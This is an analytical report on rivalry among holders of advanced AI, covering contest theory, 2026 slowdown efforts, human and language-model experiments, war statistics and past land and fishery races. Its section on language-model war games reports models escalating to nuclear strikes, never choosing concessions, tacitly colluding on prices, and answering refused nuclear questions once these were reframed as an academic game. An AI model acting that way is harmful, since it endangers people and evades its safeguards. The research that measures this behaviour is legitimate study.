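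Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide its progress for some time can build a lead before its rival responds. In the example just given, the agreement survives only if this delay is no more than about 0.6 of the time a racing firm needs to add one unit of capability. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman find instead that information is dangerous, because the teams in their model choose only once. Learning that a rival is close then gives a team a reason to hurry but no way to punish cheating. Information is more useful when rivals can respond to what they learn, so inspections should come with an agreed response to violations.

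### The attempts to slow down in 2026

Companies in the United States tried to start such an arrangement in 2026. They are not holders as defined here, because they answer to governments, but they faced much the same problem. In late July, employees of the leading laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). In their letter, quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked for an international effort. American companies and officials also feared losing their lead to China, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

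Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, followed in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The essay proposes three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to allowing the evaluators in without waiting for anyone else. Fudenberg and Koh point out that evaluators of this kind shorten the period in which a company can cheat unnoticed.

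The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI expressed support on the day the essay appeared. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. A leader does benefit if everyone's position is frozen, but in Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium with restraint, a leader that slows down lets its rival catch up before the two go on together. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the leader has the most reason to want a genuine pause, so Anthropic's lead doesn't show that the offer was insincere.

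On 18 September, four subscribers to chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI sued the companies. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the subscribers allege that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

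In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can voluntarily sustain restraint without a contract, as long as the risk is high enough and each can see what the other is doing. If the risk is lower, an agreement would need someone to enforce it. Amodei had asked for a narrow government waiver to cover safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said companies need not wait for one. Huamani reports that Senator Josh Hawley ruled out any exemption and that President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

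In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI may improve itself and the pace of frontier development. Amodei rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. A law could solve the commitment problem among American companies because a court could punish any that broke the limits, but no court has that power over both the United States and China. He welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but such a hotline would not show either country how fast the other was moving.

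## Experiments with people and with AI agents

In contest models, rivals calculate correctly and want only the prize. Real people in contest experiments usually spend more than the models predict. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 experiments on Tullock's contest, 28 of which found significant overspending. The median excess over the equilibrium amount was 72%, and among those 28 experiments the excess ranged from 10% to 256%.

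In the standard design, each subject receives some money (the endowment) and decides how much of it to bid for a prize, usually over a series of rounds. A lottery picks the winner under the rules of Tullock's contest with r = 1. In the earliest of these experiments, in 1989, Millner and Pratt had pairs of subjects compete for $8 and changed the pairs every round. The average bid was well above the equilibrium bid of $2.

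An excess of 72% would raise the dissipation rate from 50% to 86% for two rivals and from 75% to 129% for four, so four rivals would together spend more than the prize was worth. The average subject did lose money in several of the experiments.

The excess also grows with the number of rivals. Sheremeta reports rates of overspending that Lim and colleagues measured in groups of two, four and nine, and these imply the following totals:

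| Rivals | Predicted total, as a share of the prize | Overspending | Actual total, as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 30% | 65% |
| 4 | 75% | 61% | 121% |
| 9 | 89% | 230% | 293% |

In equilibrium, total bids never exceed the value of the prize. If holders behaved like these subjects, dividing power among many of them would be much more wasteful than the theory suggests. But a bad bid in a laboratory costs a subject only a few dollars of the experimenter's money. Subjects bid less when they had to earn their endowment, and holders racing for space would be spending their own resources.

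### Why people overspend

Some of the overspending is probably error. Sheremeta tested this by having groups of four compete for a prize of 120, where the equilibrium bid is 22.5. Subjects who had 60 to spend bid 29.3 on average, and subjects who had 40 bid 21.0. People bidding at random would have averaged 30 and 20. Both budgets covered the equilibrium bid, so their size shouldn't have mattered. But if people make mistakes, a bigger budget leaves room for bigger ones. People with more money may also be more willing to spend it. The two experiments that found no significant overspending both gave subjects little to spend compared with the prize. The pattern may not hold at larger budgets, since Chowdhury and Marini (2024) note in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* that overspending in the pooled data first rises with the budget and then falls.

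People also seem to enjoy winning. After 30 rounds of one experiment, Sheremeta offered the subjects a prize of zero and told them they would still have to pay their bids. More than 40% bid anyway, and those who bid more for the zero prize had also tended to bid more for the real one. Some may have been confused or felt that the experimenter expected a bid. Status may also be a motive. Mago and colleagues fitted a model in which people care about how their earnings compare with their rivals', and 67% of their subjects behaved as if they wanted to earn more than their rivals.

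Among holders of advanced AI, better calculation would remove the mistakes, but it would not reduce a desire to win or to outrank others.

The models underestimate how much people spend, but they predict fairly well what makes people spend more or less. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, concludes that experiments support most of these predictions, including that unevenly matched rivals compete less hard.

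### What brings spending down

Talking greatly reduces the waste from conflict. When Cason and colleagues let two contestants communicate, the contestants usually agreed to bid almost nothing. Kimbrough and Sheremeta let one subject offer the other a payment to avoid the contest, and pairs learned to avoid it even when nothing enforced the deal. In related experiments, subjects often settled the dispute with a coin toss, even when one of them was stronger or the loser was free to fight anyway.

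The subjects kept promises they could have broken, so these results are more hopeful than the theory of commitment problems would lead us to expect. But the subjects had little to gain by breaking their promises, and neither side was about to become much more powerful than the other.

Dividing the prize in proportion to the bids, instead of giving all of it to one winner, also brings spending closer to the equilibrium. This may be partly because nobody wins outright, and partly because subjects can see more clearly what they get for an extra unit of spending. In experiments by Chowdhury and colleagues, bids under this rule moved towards the equilibrium as subjects gained experience. Experience seems to help less when a lottery decides the winner, because subjects who bid too much sometimes win, which encourages them to do it again. In one lottery contest, both men and women bid more than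 the equilibrium amount on average over 30 rounds.

A race for the cosmic endowment would probably resemble the proportional version, since rivals can divide billions of galaxies. That would reduce what people waste beyond the equilibrium level, but the equilibrium itself would still be wasteful.

### War games with language models

More recently, researchers have replaced the human subjects with language models. The models lose nothing real when they lose a game, and most games last a few dozen turns at most. Nobody has shown that how current models play predicts how later systems, or states that use such systems, will behave. The experiments are more useful for finding out which conditions make conflict more likely.

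Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, ran 320 games with GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, 20 for each model under each of four conditions. In every round each agent chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The best result for an agent was to attack a rival that did nothing, followed by peace, then mutual attack, and the worst was to do nothing while a rival attacked. The share of games that ended in war was:

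| Condition | All four models | Claude Sonnet only |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 65% | 0% |
| Two agents that can send messages | 42.5% | 0% |
| Three agents | 81.3% | 30% |
| Two agents told that the game lasts 10 rounds | 100% | 100% |

Part of the increase with three agents comes from having one more agent that might attack. But Sonnet never attacked in the two-agent games without a known end, so the extra rival must also have changed Sonnet's choices. A known end was worse still. An agent has no future peace to protect in the last round, so it expects an attack then, which leaves no peace to protect in the round before, and so on back to the start. War broke out in the first round in 60 of the 80 games with a known end.

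The choice of model mattered about as much as the conditions. Across all four conditions, GPT-5 fought in 96.3% of its games and Sonnet in 32.5%. The rules also made peace harder because an attack ended the game, so the victim could not retaliate. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint depends on the expectation of a response.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers, choosing each turn from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side made nuclear threats or displays in every game. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. A model reached all-out nuclear war in three games. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two games the simulation's random accidents turned an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2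 into full-scale war.

No model ever chose any of the eight concessions among the 30 options, even a symbolic one. Nuclear threats and strikes led the opponent to de-escalate only 25% of the time. These results seem to count against the idea that AI advisers would find the settlements that rational rivals should prefer to war. However, Payne had assigned the models roles, including a leader with a high tolerance for risk, and every game produced a winner.

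Deadlines again made a large difference. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in open-ended games and lost all four that it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75%. Only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. Even so, a model that seems restrained in one setting may not be in another.

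Models behave much more mildly when they answer single questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike in between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of answers, and an actual strike in less than 2%. When the researchers asked a model the same crisis question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, which may partly reflect real differences in doctrine. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike raised the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek, but made no significant difference for five of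 the eight models.

The same benchmark included questions about whether to cooperate with arms-control agreements. GLM and Gemini refused about 70% of the time. But when the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of these questions, the eight models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Much of the apparent refusal may therefore have come from limiting the models to yes or no.

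*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine models ran a fictional nuclear power competing for a resource. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. Several models refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use, but all nine took part once the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game.

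Concern about this kind of behaviour dates from 2024, when Rivera and colleagues had an earlier generation of models run invented nations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that every model escalated at first, though peaceful actions remained more common than escalation. Some models started arms races, a few of which ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

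### Shared resources

Rivals can also waste a resource by using it up too quickly. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of the same model each managed one user's electricity for 24 rounds. They drew on a shared reserve that refilled fastest when half full. The researchers told each agent to keep its own supply going and warned that heavy use could reduce what was available later. The agents could not communicate, and the researchers did not ask them to cooperate. The researchers ran the experiment 180 times with GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3.

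The agents' combined demand on the reserve was 11 kilowatt-hours each round. When the reserve could regain at least that much, all three models kept it at a healthy level. When it could regain at most 9.2 kilowatt-hours, they ran it down, and over the whole run it averaged between 39% and 58% below the level at which it refilled fastest. The agents could have prevented this by cutting some of their own use.

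The researchers also calculated that purely selfish users would preserve the reserve if they valued each round 95% as much as the one before, but at 90% would run it down at least as far as the models did on average. Short-sightedness therefore seems to explain the loss better than selfishness. Holders that cared about the distant future might manage a renewable resource like this one better, but unclaimed galaxies do not grow back, so patient holders would have less reason to leave any for later.

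*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that in *GovSim*, a set of simulations from 2024, only a small fraction of models sustained a shared resource such as a fishery. The others failed mostly because they did not think through the long-term effects of taking more. Agents in a later experiment did better when they explicitly considered those effects.

### How AI agents compare with people

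Most of these experiments had no human players. One exception is *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), which gave six models and groups of students the same briefings and choices in four crisis simulations. In the first round, the models picked the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time, depending on the model. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. All six models chose harsher actions in the second round, as did the students, who fell somewhere in the middle of the models' range. Payne notes that when Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same US–China crisis in 2024, the models were significantly more aggressive.

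In simpler games, the models have often cooperated more than people. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested Qwen models of six sizes in a game where four players can contribute to a common fund. Each token contributed gives 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group receives 1.6 and the contributor loses 0.6. People usually start by contributing about half of what they have and then give less each round. The models' contributions stayed level or rose, and did not drop even in an announced final round.

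That isn't true of models in general. Teo also describes a benchmark by Affonso in which 25 models played 38 games and cooperation varied 48-fold among the models. They stopped cooperating in the last round when they knew it was the last. Models trained to reason at length also contribute less to common funds, so the extra cooperation may fade as models become more capable.

Teo found no experiments comparing people and language models in Tullock's contest or the all-pay auction, the comparison that would matter most for a race into space. *Not Yet* (2026) reports that people outperformed language models in a tournament of a related game, Colonel Blotto, in which two sides divide fixed forces among several battlefields. Because the forces are fixed, the game tests how well players use them but not how much they would choose to spend.

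Capable models tend to play close to the equilibrium in other games. If they did the same in a contest, they would not overspend as people do, but they would still waste as much as the theory predicts. They might also spend less than the theory predicts. In simulated markets, language models have kept prices above the competitive level without being told to, and similar tacit collusion in a contest would save resources.

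## The historical record on the number of great powers and war

Political scientists have long asked whether the number of great powers affects how often states go to war. They call the distribution of power among states *polarity*. In a *unipolar* system, one state is far stronger than the rest. In a *bipolar* system, two roughly equal states dominate, and in a *multipolar* system, three or more states of similar rank compete. The usual examples are, in order, the years after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the Cold War, and Europe before the First World War.

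None of these arrangements is a singleton. Even in the 1990s, when the United States was far stronger than any other country, other governments kept their own armies and answered to no higher authority. The record can therefore suggest which kind of divided power is most dangerous, but it contains no world government for comparison.

### Which number should be safest

Karl Deutsch and David Singer argued in 1964 that having more great powers makes war less likely. Two sides face the same enemy in every dispute, but when there are several, an opponent on one issue may be an ally on the next, so states have a reason not to let any quarrel go too far. A state with several rivals also has to divide its attention among them, so it reacts less strongly to each rival's new weapons, and arms races build up more slowly.

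Kenneth Waltz drew the opposite conclusion from divided attention, because a government watching many rivals is more likely to misjudge one of them. He also thought that superpowers could restrain their allies, as the United States did when Britain and France seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* contrasts this with Germany in 1914. Austria-Hungary was Germany's only ally in Europe, so Germany backed it against Serbia and ended up in a world war.

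John Mearsheimer, who also favoured bipolarity, pointed out that more powers means more pairs that could fight. Two powers form one pair, five form ten and eight form 28. In 1990 he predicted that wars among European states would return once the Cold War ended. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* (2023) calls this prediction highly inaccurate, since even the war in Ukraine has not set all of Europe's powers against one another.

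William Wohlforth thinks a single dominant power is safest because no other state can hope to win a contest for leadership against it, so the kind of rivalry that led to the largest wars never starts. Nuno Monteiro replies that the dominant power will still fight smaller states, because a small state that quarrels with it has no other great power to protect it and may decide to resist alone. American wars in the Balkans and the Middle East after 1991 fit this account.

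### What the statistical tests found

Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey published one of the first large tests in 1972. They used the Correlates of War, a data set on wars and national power since 1816, to measure how unequally the major powers shared population, industry and military strength. They took this measure about every five years from 1820 to 1965 and compared it with the nation-months of war among states over the next five years. Two powers that fight each other for a year add 24 nation-months. When a few states held most of the power, more war followed in the nineteenth century but less in the twentieth.

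Wayman used an updated version of the same data in 1984 to ask how large wars became once they had started. He classed a period as bipolar if the two strongest states held more than half of the major powers' combined capabilities, and otherwise as multipolar. For 1815 to 1965, his results were:

| Distribution of power | Share of years | Share of wars that began | Share of those wars that were large |
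|---|---|---|---|
| Multipolar | 34% | 27% | about 75% |
| Bipolar | 66% | 73% | about 25% |

Wars were slightly less frequent under multipolarity, though the difference was not statistically significant. But they were much more likely to be large. Together, these differences imply that a large war was about twice as likely to begin in a multipolar year as in a bipolar one.

This apparent support for Waltz depends on where Wayman drew the line. If five powers were exactly equal, any two of them would hold 40% of the total, so 50% is not a demanding test of bipolarity. By this standard, two thirds of the period counts as bipolar, including about 80 years before 1945. Most historians would call much of that time multipolar. Wayman also found that the relationship weakened when he used other dividing lines.

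His more useful contribution may be to separate the distribution of power from the pattern of alliances. In the Second World War, power was divided among several states, but nearly all of them belonged to one of two hostile blocs. In the early 1970s there were two superpowers, but the blocs around them had loosened. Across the whole period, the two features were almost uncorrelated (0.01). Two dominant powers could therefore make wars smaller, as Waltz argued, and loose alliances could also make wars less likely, as Deutsch and Singer argued.

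The evidence on alliances is mixed. In the twentieth century, less war followed when alliances loosened, with a correlation of −0.56 between the two changes. In the nineteenth century, blocs tended to break up before wars. Wayman suggests that states expecting a war may have left their alliances to keep their options open, in which case the danger of war loosened the alliances, rather than looser alliances leading to war.

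Mansfield (1992), in *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War*, found that war was most frequent when power was moderately concentrated, and less frequent when concentration was very low or very high. This could explain why results change with the period studied, since greater concentration would go with more war in periods when concentration was mostly low, and with less war in periods when it was mostly high. Mansfield also found that the effect of adding another major power depends on how unequal the powers are. If so, the number of powers alone does not predict how much war there will be.

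The tests also give conflicting results on how long wars last. Michael Haas concluded in 1970 that bipolar systems have fewer but longer wars. *The Magnitude of Warfare Revisited* (Nilsson, 2021) instead found longer wars in systems with more poles. Nilsson studied wars from 1816 to 1992 using five measures of polarity and a hazard model, which estimates how likely an ongoing war is to end soon. He describes the results as initial support for the idea that wars last longer when there are more poles.

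### Why the answers conflict

Researchers disagree partly because they count different wars. The Cold War looks peaceful if they count only wars between great powers, but much less so if they include the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Cambodia. Multipolarity looks bad when measured by deaths, because both world wars began under it. The Stimson Center concludes that multipolar periods have more wars, but that these tend to be civil wars and small conflicts. This is nearly the reverse of what Wayman found for wars involving major powers.

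Researchers also disagree about which periods were multipolar. The Stimson Center found that one study classed 1919 as unipolar, another as multipolar with evenly matched powers, and a third as multipolar with unevenly matched powers. The Correlates of War index of national power relies heavily on population and heavy industry, and it puts China ahead of the United States in the 1990s, which few observers would accept.

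Alliances are even harder to measure. Wayman's index ranks the 1950s as the most bipolar decade since Napoleon. A rival index by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita ranks the 1950s among the four most multipolar decades, because it gives minor powers the same weight as major ones. In 1960, a grouping of Finland and Mongolia added as much to that index as NATO did.

Even with better measurement, there would be very few cases to study. The number of major powers in Wayman's data varied only between four and eight, and the overall distribution of power changed only a few times. Each of these changes coincided with other changes that could also have affected war, such as new weapons, new ideologies and the end of empires.

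Nuclear weapons are the largest complication because they appeared in 1945, at the same time as the two superpowers. The peace between them could be due to bipolarity, to nuclear weapons or to both. Waltz himself wrote in 1993 that nuclear weapons would give a multipolar world much of the simplicity of a bipolar one.

Ted Hopf's 1991 study of Europe from 1495 to 1559 helps to separate the two explanations, because it covers a shift from several great powers to two, long before nuclear weapons. Europe was about as unstable after the change as before it. Hopf thought the ease of attack explained this better than the number of powers did. One comparison cannot settle the matter, but this one suggests that having only two great powers is not enough to keep the peace.

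### How much a long peace proves

Great powers have fought each other about once a decade over the past five centuries, according to Levy (2017), in *War and Peace*. They did so only three times in the twentieth century and arguably not at all since 1945, which is the longest such peace in 500 years. The 1945 date is arguable because American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea, when China may already have been a great power.

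How surprising this is depends on what one expected. If wars start at random at a steady rate, the chance of having none for t years is e^(−rate × t). For the 81 years from 1945 to 2026, the results are:

| Expected rate | Chance of no such war in 81 years |
|---|---|
| One per decade | 0.03% |
| Three per century | 9% |
| Two per century | 20% |
| One per century | 44% |

The old rate of one war per decade has almost certainly ended, but it had fallen well before superpowers or nuclear weapons existed. The last two rows are for wars on the scale of the world wars. Bear Braumoeller, interviewed in Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*, estimates that one or two of these occur per century. He thinks another 70 to 75 years would have to pass without one before anyone could be confident that the rate had changed. This is consistent with the formula, which gives about a 5% chance of a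 150-year gap at a rate of two per century.

The formula may make the long peace look more surprising than it is, because wars come in clusters, which makes long gaps between them more common. Levy (2014), in *War in the modern great power system*, found in data from 1495 to 1975 that a new war is most likely while another is under way, and that this effect ends when the first war does. The *Hemoclysm Working Paper* notes that the nineteenth century had two long periods of peace between great powers. The second lasted from 1871 until the First World War began in 1914.

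Lewis Fry Richardson discovered that the death tolls of wars have a *heavy tail*, meaning that extremely deadly wars are rare but much more common than they would be if death tolls followed a bell curve. Researchers usually describe the tail with a power law, in which the share of wars that kill more than x people is (m/x)^a, where m is the smallest death toll counted. Estimates of a for wars between states are around 0.5. If m is 1,000 battle deaths, one war in ten would kill more than 100,000 people and one in 100 would kill more than 10 million. This roughly fits the 95 wars between states that the Correlates of War lists from 1816 to 2007. The Second World War passed 10 million battle deaths, and the First came close.

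When a is below 1, the largest war in a sample can account for most of the deaths. A comparison of deaths under bipolarity and multipolarity therefore depends mostly on which periods contained a world war. If the Cuban missile crisis had led to nuclear war, bipolarity would look like the deadliest arrangement on record.

### What rivalry costs in peacetime

Rivals also pay to prepare for wars that may never happen. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, or SIPRI (2026), estimates that the world spent $2,887 billion on its armed forces in 2025. That was 2.5% of world output, the highest share since 2009 according to Arab News' *Global military spending rises 2.9 percent despite US decline over Ukraine freeze* (2026). The 100 largest arms companies had record revenue of $766 billion in the same year, as Ruitenberg (2026) reports in *Global arms-industry revenue climbs to record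 in 2025, SIPRI reports*. Most of this revenue is probably already counted in military budgets, because governments are the main buyers.

The burden varies widely by country. The United States spent 3.1% of its output, China an estimated 1.7% and Russia 7.5%. Ukraine spent 40%, which shows how much a large war can cost even a country with foreign help.

Contest models in which rivals can seize each other's entire output predict much more arming than this. For two equal holders to spend only 2.5% on arms, the decisiveness of weapons, r, would have to be about 0.026, whereas economists often use 1. Most states' output is probably much harder to seize than these models assume.

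The 2.5% is only a rough measure of waste. A singleton would still need some police and soldiers, and some of today's spending may prevent wars, but budgets leave out costs such as lost trade. The share was higher for most of the Cold War, which is consistent with two rivals arming more intensely than several do, although much else has changed since then.

In resources alone, a century of military spending at today's rate of 2.5% of output would cost nearly as much as both world wars, if the wars used up a third of world output while they lasted. The century of spending would add up to two and a half years of output. The wars lasted about ten years between them, so they would have used a little over three. By 1943, the United States was putting about two fifths of its national income into the war and Germany about 70%. This comparison leaves out the ruined cities and the deaths, which were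 about 1% of the people then alive in the first war and 3% in the second.

Most economies recovered from the wars within a decade or two. At the rate Ord calculated for the expansion of the universe, a ten-year delay would shrink the reachable volume by only about one part in 500 million. Rivalry on the historical scale would therefore take away very little of the long-run future unless a war ended civilization or permanently changed who controlled it.

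### What carries over to holders of advanced AI

Holders of advanced AI may not want what past states wanted. In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow collected data on wars since 1648 and concluded that rising and dominant powers fought mostly for standing, and only rarely for security or material gain. He expects war among them to become much rarer because it no longer brings standing. AI systems that didn't care about standing would lack this motive, but the people who controlled them could still have it. Lebow's finding also doesn't explain why rivals fail to settle a dispute over standing without fighting, a question Fearon's account of war addresses.

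Power could shift much faster than in the past. The Stimson Center notes that the United States had only the world's 19th-largest military in 1939 and the most powerful one five years later. Its rivals could see the factories and ships being built. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that superintelligence could emerge very quickly if AI systems speed up their own development, which rivals would find much harder to observe.

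AI systems can also copy themselves. A state that lost a million soldiers in an earlier century needed a generation to replace them, but a holder that lost a million AI systems could restore them as soon as it had enough computers. Holders could also move computers from civilian to military work much faster than states converted car factories in the 1940s. A holder's peacetime forces would then be a poor guide to its strength in war, and a rival could use a truce to prepare in secret. Machines, chips and energy would still limit what the copies could do, and these are easier to detect than software.

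States have attacked rivals because they feared those rivals would suddenly grow too strong. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that this would happen with AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and the leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. But a government might accept the risk of nuclear war if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

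Dangerous capabilities may also spread to many more groups. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, report that 61 armed conflicts involving at least one state were active in 2024, the most since records began in 1946. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023. We can't use statistics about four to eight major powers to predict what would happen with hundreds of holders. A thousand holders would form 499,500 pairs, but most might have nothing to fight about.

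Small wars can become large when great powers join opposite sides. Kempkey and colleagues model the chance of this by multiplying the rate of small conflicts, the share that draw in great powers, the share of those that create pressure to escalate, and the share of those that nobody defuses. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 out of 100 small conflicts draw in great powers on opposite sides, and that one of those 20 comes close to a great-power war. The expected number of great-power wars is then 0.1 if diplomacy succeeds 90% of the time and 0.2 if it succeeds 80% of the time.

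No proxy conflict escalated to full war between the superpowers during the Cold War. Kempkey and colleagues credit this partly to direct communication and to leaders having hours to decide, and they fear that AI could give leaders less time and more false information. They judge the direction of these effects but not their size, and their argument assumes that advanced AI spreads to smaller states and groups. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AI could also reduce human error and help monitor arms-control agreements.

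The greatest difference from the past may be that a victory could be permanent. Germany lost a world war in 1918 and started another 21 years later. If the winner of a war between holders of advanced AI could use superintelligence to prevent any recovery, it would gain permanent dominance instead of a few decades of it, so a holder could rationally accept a much more destructive war. Such a victory would end both the rivalry and the protection that divided power provides. Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces.

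If no victory is permanent, holders have to keep avoiding disaster. Rendall and colleagues consider it nearly certain that nuclear deterrence will fail in the long run. A 1% risk each year adds up to a 63% risk over a century, and disaster becomes nearly certain over a thousand years. Holders would need to keep the average risk below about one in 1.4 million per year to have an even chance of lasting a million years without a war that ends civilization. In space, great distances might bring the risk that low if they made attack much harder than defence.

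## Measured waste in past races for unowned resources

People have often raced for land, fish, trading profits and other things that went to whoever took them first, and economists have measured some of the resulting waste. If contest models are right, waste should be high while a claim depends on arriving first and fall once claims are secure. The evidence mostly fits, but securing the claims often had drawbacks of its own.

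### Land and timber in the American West

The Homestead Act of 1862 let a settler claim up to 160 acres of federal land for a small fee and own it fully after living there and farming it for five years. Settlers couldn't outbid each other for a good plot, so they competed by arriving first. Anderson and Hill argued in *The Race for Property Rights* (1990) that such a race can waste the value of the land. Palmer describes the problem in *Property, the Indispensable Framework for Peace, Progress, Prosperity* (2006) as people spending money to live on land and improve it before it could earn anything.

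Suppose a plot would lose a settler $50 a year until a railway arrived, and would then be worth $500. Someone who already owned it would wait for the railway and gain the full $500. If the plot instead went to whoever settled it first, settlers would try to arrive before one another, until they came ten years early and their losses used up the whole $500. But a settler who lost only $30 a year could come just over ten years early, lose about $300 and keep about $200. Libecap (2006), in *The Assignment of Property Rights on the Western Frontier*, makes the general point that a race does not waste everything if some claimants have lower costs than others and the winner's title is secure.

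In parts of Oklahoma, claimants to free land lined up at a boundary and rushed in at a signal, until officials replaced the rush with a lottery in 1901 (Cook 2018, *Oklahoma's Land Lottery*). Bohanon and Coelho (1998) concluded in *The Costs of Free Land* that competing for the land used up some, and possibly all, of its benefit to participants. The amount lost differed between the rush and the lottery. Land and census records suggest that newspapers greatly exaggerated the crowds, so any estimate of waste based on their reports is probably too high.

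The figures for timber are more exact. Lumber companies wanted large tracts, but the law offered western forest only in plots of up to 160 acres for individual settlers. The companies therefore paid agents, who hired people to pose as settlers, obtain title and hand it over. *Property Rights, Nineteenth-Century Federal Timber Policy, and the Conservation Movement* (Libecap and Johnson, 1979) calculates what this deception cost the California Redwood Company, which used 400 such people in 1883. The company paid $1,120 for a plot. Under the simplest law, $400 of this went to the government and the deception used up $670, or 60% of the price. Under a law that required the false settler to live and build on the land, deception used up 78%. These figures leave out bribes, because bribes transfer money without using up resources.

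If half of the claims at six land offices in the Pacific Northwest were fraudulent, the total waste there between 1881 and 1907 was about $16.7 million, more than the $12.7 million the government earned from selling the land. Most of this waste came from the rules about who could own forest, and much less came from the rush to claim land. The lumberman Frederick Weyerhaeuser avoided the problem by buying more than 900,000 acres from a railway that already had title. From 1891 the government increasingly kept western forests for itself, which ended private claims in those places and therefore the fraud.

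Cattle ranchers, by contrast, lost claims that had once been fairly secure. In the 1870s and 1880s they divided the open range among themselves, limited their herds and kept outsiders away. Then homesteaders began to claim plots in the middle of the ranches, and federal officials removed the ranchers' fences. According to a complaint that Libecap quotes, the only protection left to a rancher was to "keep his range eaten to the ground" so that nobody else would want it. The cattle weighed less, had fewer calves and were more likely to die in a drought.

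Some of the homesteaders' spending produced working farms, but many of those farms failed. In three Montana counties, the number of farms fell by 43% between 1916 and 1930. Libecap blames drought and the legal limit on plot size, which left farms too small to survive a few bad harvests. These failures are therefore poor evidence about the cost of racing.

Native nations lived on the land, and many held it under treaties, so it was also not really unowned. Settlers eventually claimed about 270 million acres as homesteads, according to *Late Homesteading* (Allen and Leonard, 2024). Most of these claims came after the government had broken up much of the treaty land, and Allen and Leonard argue that the government used them to make the dispossession permanent, even where it lost the legal dispute. Their book *Why the Rush?* (2026) adds that homesteading gave the United States control of contested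 territory without military force. The hurry that wasted settlers' money therefore helped the government, and Native people lost the most. Holders of advanced AI might hurry to claim resources in space for a similar reason, since a claim is harder to reverse once somebody has settled it.

### Pacific halibut

Nobody owned the halibut off Alaska until they were caught. Regulators limited the total catch each year, so a boat could increase its share only by fishing faster than the others. Almost any boat could join, and about 3,500 did. Regulators responded by shortening the season, which fell from about 125 days in 1975 to 25 in 1980, and to two or three by the late 1980s (Kotlarov 2018, *Development and Evolution of the Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fisheries*). The extra boats were nearly pure waste, since the catch limit did not rise with the number of boats.

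In 1995 the government gave each qualifying owner a quota, a fixed share of the annual catch that the owner could use at any time in a long season or sell. Kotlarov's figures show what changed:

| | Before quotas | Under quotas |
|---|---|---|
| Length of season | 2–3 days | several months |
| Halibut killed each year by lost or abandoned gear | 1.82 million pounds | 0.18 million pounds |
| Catch compared with the limit | up to 7.6% over in some areas | 6% under on average |

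Deaths at sea also fell significantly in the first six years, because crews no longer had to choose between fishing in a storm and missing the season.

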